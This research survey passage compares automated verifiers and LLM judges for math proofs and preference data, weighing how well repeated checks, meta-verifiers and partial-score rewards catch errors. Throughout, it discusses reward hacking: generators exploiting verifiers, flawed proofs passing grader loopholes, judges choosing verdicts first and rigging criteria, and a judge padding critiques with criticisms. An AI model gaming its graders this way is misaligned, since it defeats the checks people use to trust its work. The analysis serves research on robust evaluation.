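A generator that had only learned to exploit its verifier would not have done this well with human graders. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of all 20 fully solved problems had passed every check, and that the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs of the other problems. If the experts rejected none of the proofs that passed every check, the checks made no errors in 20 proofs, but the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

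The contests don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because no version of the model trained without it competed. Two of the other published tests depend on the verifier's scores. On 91 problems at the level of Chinese high-school competitions, for example, the verifier ranked DeepSeekMath-V2 above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with that verifier.

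A long search also gives flawed proofs more chances to pass the checks than a single attempt does. A flaw that each check finds 30% of the time has about a one-in-eight-billion chance of surviving 64 independent checks, but a flaw that each check finds only 5% of the time survives about 4% of the time. If the search produces 100 proofs with flaws this hard to find, there is a 98% chance that at least one passes every check.

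### Other systems that use repeated checks

Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, explain why revision makes such flaws more common. The solver fixes the errors that the grader finds, and the ones it misses remain. After enough rounds, a proof can be badly wrong and still pass the grader. In an earlier system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the solutions to 28 of 30 hard olympiad-style problems passed the internal grader five times in a row, yet most were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced this partly to a loophole in the grader's instructions, and one solution passed despite an explicit statement that it was incomplete.

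They suspect that DeepSeekMath-V2 checks each proof 64 times for this reason, at an estimated cost of up to $3,000 a problem. Their own remedy is to take a doubtful claim out of the proof and have the model try to prove both the claim and its negation without seeing the original argument. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 55% on the 30 problems. A version without this step scored 34.3%, though it could use as many tokens as the full system needed on its hardest problem. The same model grades the proofs of these claims, so it can still accept a false claim.

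The closest thing to an independent replication comes from NVIDIA. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model that was entered in the 2026 olympiad. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. The system used a search much like DeepSeek's and accepted a proof only if two versions of the model approved it in all 16 checks. It accepted proofs for four problems, and all four got full marks.

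For the other two problems, it had to submit its best-scoring proofs, which got one point each. The system's own checks had overrated these proofs by about two points in total. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 made an error of the same size, so using graders from other companies didn't remove the error, which Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot.

They also audited 300 proofs from practice problems, treating the jury's scores as correct. The table shows each rule's error rate. SFT is the version of the model trained by imitation, and RL is the version trained by reinforcement learning.

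| Rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| RL approves 8 of 8 times | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT approves 8 of 8 times | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT approve 16 of 16 times | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT approve at least 14 of 16 times | 17.0% | 59.4% |

Requiring both versions to accept a proof helped here because the two models' errors overlapped little. The drawback is that the system rejects four out of five correct proofs, which is acceptable in a search because a rejected proof can be revised or replaced.

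The 1.1% is two proofs. The jury deducted one point from one for a small formal error. The other was worthless because a counterexample disproves its main claim. Both proofs passed all 16 checks and eight more by the original Nemotron model. If each check had a 30% chance of finding the error in the worthless proof, it would have passed all 24 about once in 5,000 tries, so the chance was evidently much lower for these models.

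NVIDIA's result supports heavy repeated checking more than the meta-verifier. Moshkov and colleagues dropped the reward for self-evaluation when they trained their generator, and meta-checks made up only about an eighth of the examples for the version trained by imitation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also reruns DeepSeek's search procedure, with a 30-billion-parameter model, but it gives reason for caution about model graders too. In that paper, a DeepSeek model graded DeepSeekMath-V2 on the same 30 hard problems that Dang and colleagues used and gave it an average score of 73.8. Dang and colleagues quote a score of 61.9 from DeepSeek's human experts. Differences in how people and models give partial credit could explain some of the gap.

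### Comparing the verifier with expert annotations

A meta-verifier is more likely to catch a missed flaw if it knows what the experts found. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, built one that does. For 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems, experts marked the first fatal error and any minor errors before it, and explained what was wrong. The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, compares a verifier's analysis with these notes. An analysis gets

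- 1 if it matches the experts on every error that matters,
- 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses a minor one or adds a limited false claim,
- 0.5 if it rightly rejects the proof but misses the fatal error,
- 0 if its verdict is wrong.

People agreed with 96.7% of the meta-verifier's assessments. When gpt-oss-120b checked the proofs itself, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. Comparing reasons with a good reference was much easier than finding them, as in R-Align.

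Scoring only the verdicts also overstates a verifier's ability. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score on them dropped to 55.1% when its reasons counted. Across 11 models, the average drop was 12.3 points. Because a rejection with the wrong reasons still gets half credit, such rejections are more common than these drops suggest.

This scale and DeepSeek's product of scores penalise different failures. A correct verdict supported by an invented flaw earns 0.5 on this scale and zero under DeepSeek's product. Exaggerating a minor gap can't earn the full reward on this scale because the expert notes identify the fatal error, whereas DeepSeek's product depends on the meta-verifier to detect the exaggeration.

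Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, with these scores as the reward, and compared this with verdict-only training. They then added other improvements one at a time and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs, and the table counts only verdicts.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.28 |
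| Verdict-only reward | 65.5% | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Reward based on expert notes | 66.1% | 72.1% | 0.38 |
| … with more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 0.37 |
| … and more valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 0.58 |
| … and eight checks that must all approve | 79.4% | 85.0% | 0.64 |

Rewarding the reasons improved the verdicts only slightly. The 4.8-point gain on invalid proofs amounts to fewer than five of the 94. Kong and colleagues didn't publish scores for the trained verifiers' reasons, so the experiment doesn't show directly that the reasons improved.

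Adding about 1,200 valid proofs made a much larger difference. Most of the hard cases that experts had annotated were invalid, and training on them had made the verifier reject too many proofs. To get valid examples, Kong and colleagues had models repair faulty proofs by following the experts' corrections, and kept the repairs that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 approved. If a flaw survives the repair and these models miss it, the proof enters the training data labeled as valid. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 each accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs on the benchmark.

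The last row of the table directly tests repeated checking and shows that eight checks of the same proof nearly always give the same verdict, right or wrong. One check wrongly accepts 23% of invalid proofs, and all eight accept 15% of them. If the checks erred independently, all eight would accept fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000. Requiring all eight to accept also lowers the share of valid proofs that pass from 81.4% to 79.4%, whereas independent errors would have lowered it to about 19%.

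Kong and colleagues also categorized the invalid proofs that two verifiers had accepted. Faults in the argument, such as unjustified steps, false claims and missing parts, accounted for 88% of GPT-5.5's misses and 84% of the untrained Intern model's. GPT-5.5 seldom made such mistakes in its own proofs, so a model can avoid an error in its own work and still miss it in another proof.

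## Checking the parts of a judgement instead of the whole

In Kong and colleagues' experiment, eight checks of the same proof nearly always gave the same verdict, so repeating a broad question removes few errors. Four methods from 2026 instead use narrower questions, such as whether one claim is true or which response is better on one criterion. A narrow question may be easier to answer, and a checker that doesn't see the judge's verdict can't simply agree with it. But any mistakes in the answers still become part of the judge's training.

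### Three scores for one judgement

R-Align and RationaleRM compare a judge's reasons with reference reasons. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes DeCert, which does not use reference reasons. For each criterion, the judge writes an observation about each of two responses and names a winner. It then gives an overall verdict. Each criterion has a fixed weight. For science and code, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity.

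Soundness measures whether the judge's claims are true and whether its conclusions follow from them. A language model checks the claims against the responses. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on. Each criterion gets the score of its weakest claim, and the soundness score is the weighted geometric mean of the criterion scores.

Coverage measures whether the judgement addresses the issues that should decide the comparison. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six of these issues after reading the prompt and the responses, but not the judgement. The coverage score is the share of these issues, weighted by importance, that the judgement addresses with sound claims. Each claim can match only one issue.

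Decision support measures whether the findings justify the verdict. A criterion counts as +1 if the findings favour the chosen response, 0 for a tie and −1 if they favour the other response. If the judgement leaves a criterion open, the formula assumes the worst and counts it as −1. Then

support = (1 + weighted sum of the criteria) / 2

Suppose a judgement shows that the chosen response is better on correctness and instructions but doesn't mention completeness or clarity. The weighted sum is 0.40 + 0.25 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.30, so the support score is 0.65. Calling the other two criteria ties would raise it to 0.825.

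The overall quality of the reasons is the geometric mean of the three scores:

quality = (soundness × coverage × support)^(1/3)

In a published example, a user asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One response gives the right answer, 6.62 hours. The other divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and gets about five minutes. Two judgements pick the right response, but only one identifies the conversion error. The other describes the five-minute answer as factually correct and relies mostly on presentation.

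| Score | Judgement that finds the error | Judgement that accepts the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.944 | 0.232 |
| Coverage | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Decision support | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Geometric mean | 0.981 | 0.488 |

An ordinary average would give the flawed judgement 0.577. The difference is greater in extreme cases. For example, a judgement with two perfect scores and a zero has an average of 0.67 but a geometric mean of zero.

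The flawed judgement's perfect support score is odd because claims that fail the soundness check aren't supposed to count towards support. At least one criterion with an unsound claim apparently still counted as a win.

### Learning from judgements that are all correct

To build training data, Sun and colleagues took about 12,000 response pairs from HelpSteer3 and sampled eight judgements of each, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They ranked the judgements by

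total = (verdict + 0.5 × quality) / 1.5

where the verdict term is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right verdict scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, so good reasons can't lift a wrong verdict above a right one.

If the eight judgements include both right and wrong verdicts, the best and worst form a pair for DPO. If all eight verdicts are right, a method that uses only verdicts has nothing to compare. DeCert still pairs the judgement that has the best reasons with the one that has the worst, provided their quality differs by more than 0.25. The two judgements about the speed of light differ by 0.49, so they can form a pair. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs came from groups where every verdict was right. DeCert does not use groups where every verdict is wrong.

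The DeCert judge built from Qwen3-8B averaged 64.1 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 60.9 for verdict-only training on the same data. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 54.8 and 51.2. These averages combine ordinary accuracy on RM-Bench with a stricter measure on JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the right response when the pair is shown in both orders.

Sun and colleagues also report a gain of up to 14.8 points on this stricter measure. The largest gain was on HelpSteer3, where the Llama judge went from 45.2% to 60.0%. But 45.2% is the score for Llama with no further training, and imitating the best judgements had already raised it to 54.1% before DPO began. Adding the pairs in which both verdicts are right to verdict-only training gives a better estimate of what the reasons contribute. This raised accuracy in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6%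 on JudgeBench, though some of the gain may come from having more training pairs.

The judge's reasons also seem to have improved. On RationaleRM's measure of agreement with human reasons, the score was 0.221 without the pairs that had two right verdicts and 0.262 with them, even though DeCert never trains on human reasons. Sun and colleagues also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. The Llama judge updated its assessment of that issue in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. Its reasons therefore depend on what the responses contain, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they may still not determine its verdict.

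### What the three scores miss

Sun and colleagues damaged 2,000 judgements to find out which flaws each score detects. They counted a flaw as detected if the score fell by more than 0.05.

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

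Each score works much better for its own task than the others would, which supports splitting the check into parts. But the combined score misses a third of the judgements with key issues removed, and it also falls in about a fifth of cases where the edit only adds true but irrelevant details. A drop of 0.05 is far smaller than the 0.25 needed to form a pair from correct verdicts, so many of the detected flaws would never affect that part of the training.

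The list of issues is the weakest part. On 500 examples annotated by people, GPT-4o-mini listed only 29% of the issues that the annotators had named, and the much more expensive GPT-4o listed 30%. If the list for the mountain question includes the layout but leaves out the factual error about boiling points, a judgement that points out the error gets no coverage credit for it. A judgement that praises the bullet points, however, makes a true claim about a listed issue, so DeCert could rank it above the first one in a training pair.

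The results also depend on how the scores are combined. An ordinary average detected the three kinds of damage at rates only two to five points below those of the geometric mean. But a Llama judge trained with the ordinary average reached only 43.0% on RM-Bench in both orders, compared with 52.9% for the geometric mean and 46.7% for verdict-only training. The small drop in detection doesn't obviously explain a ten-point loss, so repeated runs would be useful. Sun and colleagues tested the judges only on fixed pairs of responses and didn't use them to train a policy.

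### One criterion at a time

Chen and colleagues' judge, STEP-GRM, writes its own criteria for each comparison, marks each criterion as a win for A, a win for B or a tie, and then gives its verdict. A judge trained only on verdicts can choose a winner first and then mark every criterion in that response's favour.

To discourage this, Chen and colleagues trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model, which they call a probe. It receives the prompt, the two responses and one of the judge's criteria, and decides which response is better on that criterion alone. It never sees the other criteria, the judge's marks or the final verdict. The judge's reward is

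reward = verdict term + share of marks that match the probe's + 0.2 × format term

If the judge marks four criteria for A and the probe marks two of them as ties, the second term is 0.5. Because the terms are added rather than multiplied, a wrong verdict with four matching marks scores the same as a right verdict with none.

The probe checks the marks but not whether the criteria are worth using. For that, Chen and colleagues use reference rubrics during training. The same model rereads the judge's output with a reference rubric in its prompt, and each word gets a weight of

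weight = σ(5 × (log p₊ − log p))

where p₊ is the word's probability with the rubric and p its probability without it. A word that rises from 50% to 70% gets a weight of 0.84, and one that falls to 30% gets 0.07. Training reinforces the judge's words in proportion to these weights, so the judge learns to write criteria like those in the rubric without having one when in use.

Chen and colleagues measured the results on HelpSteer3, using the annotators' comments as the standard. Criterion-level accuracy is the share of the judge's marks that are correct, counting only criteria that match a human one. The last column scores how closely the judge's criteria resemble the human ones.

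| Training | Verdict accuracy | Criterion-level accuracy | Similarity of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75% | 58.62% | 30.18 |
| Verdict-only reinforcement learning | 74.93% | 54.28% | 27.43 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56% | 56.45% | 32.47 |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.15% | 63.37% | 28.76 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 65.75% | 35.25 |

Verdict-only training raised verdict accuracy by about two points but lowered criterion-level accuracy by more than four. The full method improved both. Without the reference rubrics, the judge's marks were still fairly accurate, but its criteria were less like human ones than before reinforcement learning. This could be because the judge writes the criteria that the probe checks, so it can raise its reward by choosing criteria that are easy to agree on.

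### What the probe learned from its teacher

The probe's training labels came from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which evaluated every pair criterion by criterion. Chen and colleagues kept an evaluation if its final verdict matched the preference label, without checking the marks for each criterion. This filter lets false-positive judgements through. If the larger model picked the preferred response because of its bullet points and then marked every criterion in that response's favour, the probe learned those marks as correct answers.

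Hiding the verdict from the probe doesn't fully solve this problem. The probe still receives both responses, so it could learn to predict which is better overall and give that answer for every criterion. The rise in criterion-level accuracy is evidence that it didn't always do this. But Qwen3.5-Plus, a model from the teacher's family, turned the human comments into reference evaluations and calculated this accuracy, so it may share some of the teacher's errors. Each judge's accuracy also covers a different set of criteria, because only those that match a human criterion count.

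Tests with other probes show how much depends on the teacher. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter judge's average score on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Probe | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 78.5 |
| 32 billion parameters, untrained | 78.9 |
| 4 billion parameters, trained | 79.7 |
| 8 billion parameters, trained | 79.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a probe for the task matters more than its size. The small probe is trained to reproduce the large teacher model's marks, so it may do well because it has learned some of that model's judgement, including its mistakes. They don't report how accurate the teacher's marks were.

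They also used the 8-billion-parameter STEP-GRM judge to choose preference pairs for training a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The policy averaged 48.8 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, compared with 47.1 using the best of the other reward models. The comparison didn't include the same judge with verdict-only training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the probe.

### Criteria drawn from human critiques

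*EnGRICH* describes a way to get the criteria from people. Its training data include 12,000 pairs with human critiques from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 pairs with only a verdict label. The grader, called MetaCritic, has two parts. A rubric generator reads the prompt and the two responses and lists the points that a good critique should make. A verifier then labels each point as covered correctly, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are misstated, the critique's score is

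score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three of five points and omits the other two scores 0.75. If it misstates one of those two instead of omitting it, the score drops to 0.67. As in RM-NLHF, a correct verdict earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to this score, and a wrong verdict earns nothing.

Both parts first learn from rubrics and labels that Qwen3.7-Max prepared using the human critiques. The rubric generator then keeps training alongside the judge and gets a higher reward when its rubric ranks the judge's critiques in the right order. On pairs with a human critique, the right order puts critiques with correct verdicts first, and then favours those that cover more of the human points. On the other 48,000 pairs, the order depends only on the verdicts.

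On those pairs, the rubric generator can therefore learn the same kind of shortcut as the filter in DeepSeek-GRM, for example by listing the use of bullet points as a merit. Continued training on human critiques works against this, but only for the kinds of request HelpSteer3 covers.

MetaCritic also helps when every verdict in a group is wrong, which would normally leave GRPO with nothing to compare. The system picks one of the failed critiques and has the judge try again with the rubric and the verifier's labels, but not the right answer. If the new verdict is right, the new judgement replaces the old one, and the judge trains on it as if it had written it without help.

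The system accepts the new judgement if its verdict matches the label and its format is right, whatever its reasons, so a lucky guess can become the only judgement in its group with a positive advantage. Mislabelled pairs are also probably more common in groups where every verdict is marked wrong, and on those pairs the judge is rewarded for abandoning a correct verdict.

Another gap is that the score covers only the points in the rubric. Inventing a flaw doesn't lower the score unless the flaw contradicts one of those points, and adding a long list of extra criticisms doesn't lower it either. RM-NLHF's judge exploited a reward with the same weakness by listing huge numbers of criticisms. EnGRICH showed no sign of this after one pass through the data, since its critiques stayed about as long as those of the other methods.

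### MetaCritic compared with a scalar MetaRM

The EnGRICH experiments also trained judges with RM-NLHF's method and its scalar MetaRM. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict-only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In the EnGRICH experiment, RM-NLHF was barely better than verdict-only training with one model and slightly worse with the other. The original RM-NLHF experiment used nearly three times as much data, and rewarding the reasons gained 1.9 points. The weaker result may be due to the smaller dataset or to how the EnGRICH team set up a competing method.

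Part of EnGRICH's lead comes from the second attempts, which RM-NLHF doesn't have. Without them, the Gemma judge's average falls from 70.3% to 69.3%, still two points above RM-NLHF. Without the bonus for good critiques, it falls to 68.2%. The bonus also makes right verdicts less likely to rest on flawed reasons. The rate was 17.1% with the bonus and 25.8% without it when GPT-5.5 compared the judge's critiques with the human ones.

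More human critiques led to better rubrics but barely changed the verifier's accuracy. *EnGRICH* suggests that an untrained model might serve as the verifier.

The Gemma judges then trained 4-billion-parameter policies for 100 steps. EnGRICH's policy scored 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.5% for the verdict-only judge's policy and 40.4% for RM-NLHF's. On creative writing in Arena-Hard, the scores were 21.4%, 19.2% and 19.7%, in the same order. Like RM-NLHF's own policy test, these runs were short and used prompts from HelpSteer3, so they show little about whether a policy would eventually exploit the judge.

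### A box instead of an opinion

For some errors, a simple calculation can replace the model that checks the reasons. *OmniVerifier-M1* describes a verifier that decides whether an image matches its prompt and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the error. A formula compares this box with a reference box:

overlap = area that both boxes share / total area that they cover

If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is 25 pixels to the right of the other, they share 7,500 of the 12,500 pixels they cover together. Their overlap is therefore 0.6, which is the threshold for a reward.

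The alternative was a model-based meta-verifier, Qwen3-4B, which decided whether the image verifier's written explanation of the error meant the same as a reference explanation. The table compares the two approaches after 80 training steps by accuracy on ViVerBench, a test of image verification.

| Starting model | Form of the reasons | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Minutes per step | Memory per GPU |
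|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier 7B | Box | 65.0% | 66.1% | 8.1 | 48.6 GB |
| OmniVerifier 7B | Explanation | 65.0% | 66.2% | 10.3 | 56.9 GB |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Box | 65.4% | 67.1% | 8.7 | 49.9 GB |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Explanation | 65.4% | 67.0% | 11.1 | 58.3 GB |

Accuracy was practically the same with boxes as with explanations, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that boxes do better. The advantage of boxes is speed. Training steps took about a fifth less time, and calculating a reward took 0.02 milliseconds instead of 20.

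The paper also claims that boxes prevent reward hacking. Wording can't increase the overlap between two boxes, but the verifier trained with written explanations was just as accurate, so these short runs give no evidence that it was exploiting its meta-verifier.

A verifier can also draw the right box for the wrong reason. Suppose the prompt asks for a red cup and the image shows a blue one. A verifier that flags the cup's shape draws the same box as one that flags its colour, and earns the same reward.

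The calculation also doesn't remove models from the chain, because models made the reference boxes. For some images, GPT-5 changed the prompt so that it no longer matched the image and supplied a box for the affected region. For others, the segmentation model SAM 2.1 outlined an object, and an image editor removed it. If GPT-5's box is in the wrong place, the formula rewards the verifier for repeating the mistake. When an object is missing, the verifier has to predict where it used to be, and there may be several reasonable places.

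### Which errors have a location

The overlap reward can be multiplied by the verdict reward, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. A verifier that misses an error then receives no reward and no feedback on where the error was. If it recognises 60% of mismatched images, it can learn to locate errors only from those. OmniVerifier-M1 therefore trains location separately. It adds a second copy of each mismatched image to the training data, and the reward for that copy depends only on the box.

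In a test on 200 artificially altered images, Qwen3-VL 8B located the error in 37.5% of cases before training, 66.5% after training with the product and 78.0% after training with separate exercises. Its overall accuracy on ViVerBench rose much less, from 65.4% to 67.1% and 68.0% respectively. The published results don't include the same training with a reward for verdicts alone, so it isn't clear how much of this smaller gain came from learning to locate errors.

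Results varied greatly by type of task. With separate exercises, the 7-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 71.0% on counting and from 77.0% to 85.4% on checking boxes. It fell from 72.8% to 58.9% on robotics tasks and from 59.6% to 53.5% on questions about moving objects and physics. This may be because a mistake such as a wrong number of apples can be located in the image, while a bad plan or an impossible motion sometimes can't.

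This kind of check therefore suits errors that have a definite location and that someone has already marked. In text, these include a faulty line in a program, a false date or the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. If a letter of condolence is too cold, the fault has no definite location, so judging it still requires an opinion.

### Freezing the checker or updating it

Chen and colleagues stopped training their probe before the judge's reinforcement learning began, so that the two models couldn't adapt to each other. If each kept learning from the other's output, they could agree on marks that had little to do with the responses, much as a self-rewarding model can become more confident in its own mistakes. Freezing the checker prevents this, but the judge's output keeps changing, and RM-NLHF's frozen MetaRM became steadily less accurate as a result.

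EnGRICH freezes its verifier but keeps updating its rubric generator. Freezing both lowered the Gemma judge's average accuracy from 70.3% to 66.7%, which is worse than with verdict-only training. In RM-NLHF's short experiment, freezing MetaRM reduced performance by less than a point.

The rubric generator takes only the prompt and the responses as input, so changes in the judge's critiques can't directly explain this larger loss. More likely, the loss arose because the generator first learned to write rubrics from HelpSteer3 alone and then had to write them for unfamiliar data, including safety questions and fiction. When the judge trained without MetaCritic's feedback on the 48,000 pairs that had no human critiques, it averaged 67.4%, slightly better than with frozen rubrics. Updating the rubric generator probably helped by training it on new kinds of task.

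| Checker | What it reads from the judge | While the judge trains | Source of its training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM's probe | One criterion | Frozen | A larger model's marks |
| EnGRICH's verifier | The whole critique | Frozen | A model's labels |
| EnGRICH's rubric generator | Nothing | Updated | Human critiques and verdict labels |
| RM-NLHF's MetaRM | The whole judgement | Updated | Human critiques |

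Both updated checkers had outside labels to learn from during training. STEP-GRM's probe had none for the new criteria its judge wrote, so updating it would have meant returning to the teacher or learning from the judge. Freezing the probe was safer, but it also gave the judge 500 steps to learn the probe's fixed mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that the judge and the probe agreed at a stable rate throughout training, but this would also happen if the judge had learned those mistakes. The comparison with human comments is better evidence that the marks improved.

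DeCert runs all its checks before training begins, on judgements that other models or the untrained judge wrote. Nothing scores what the judge writes during training, so it can't learn new ways to raise its score, but the checks also can't correct any new faults it develops.
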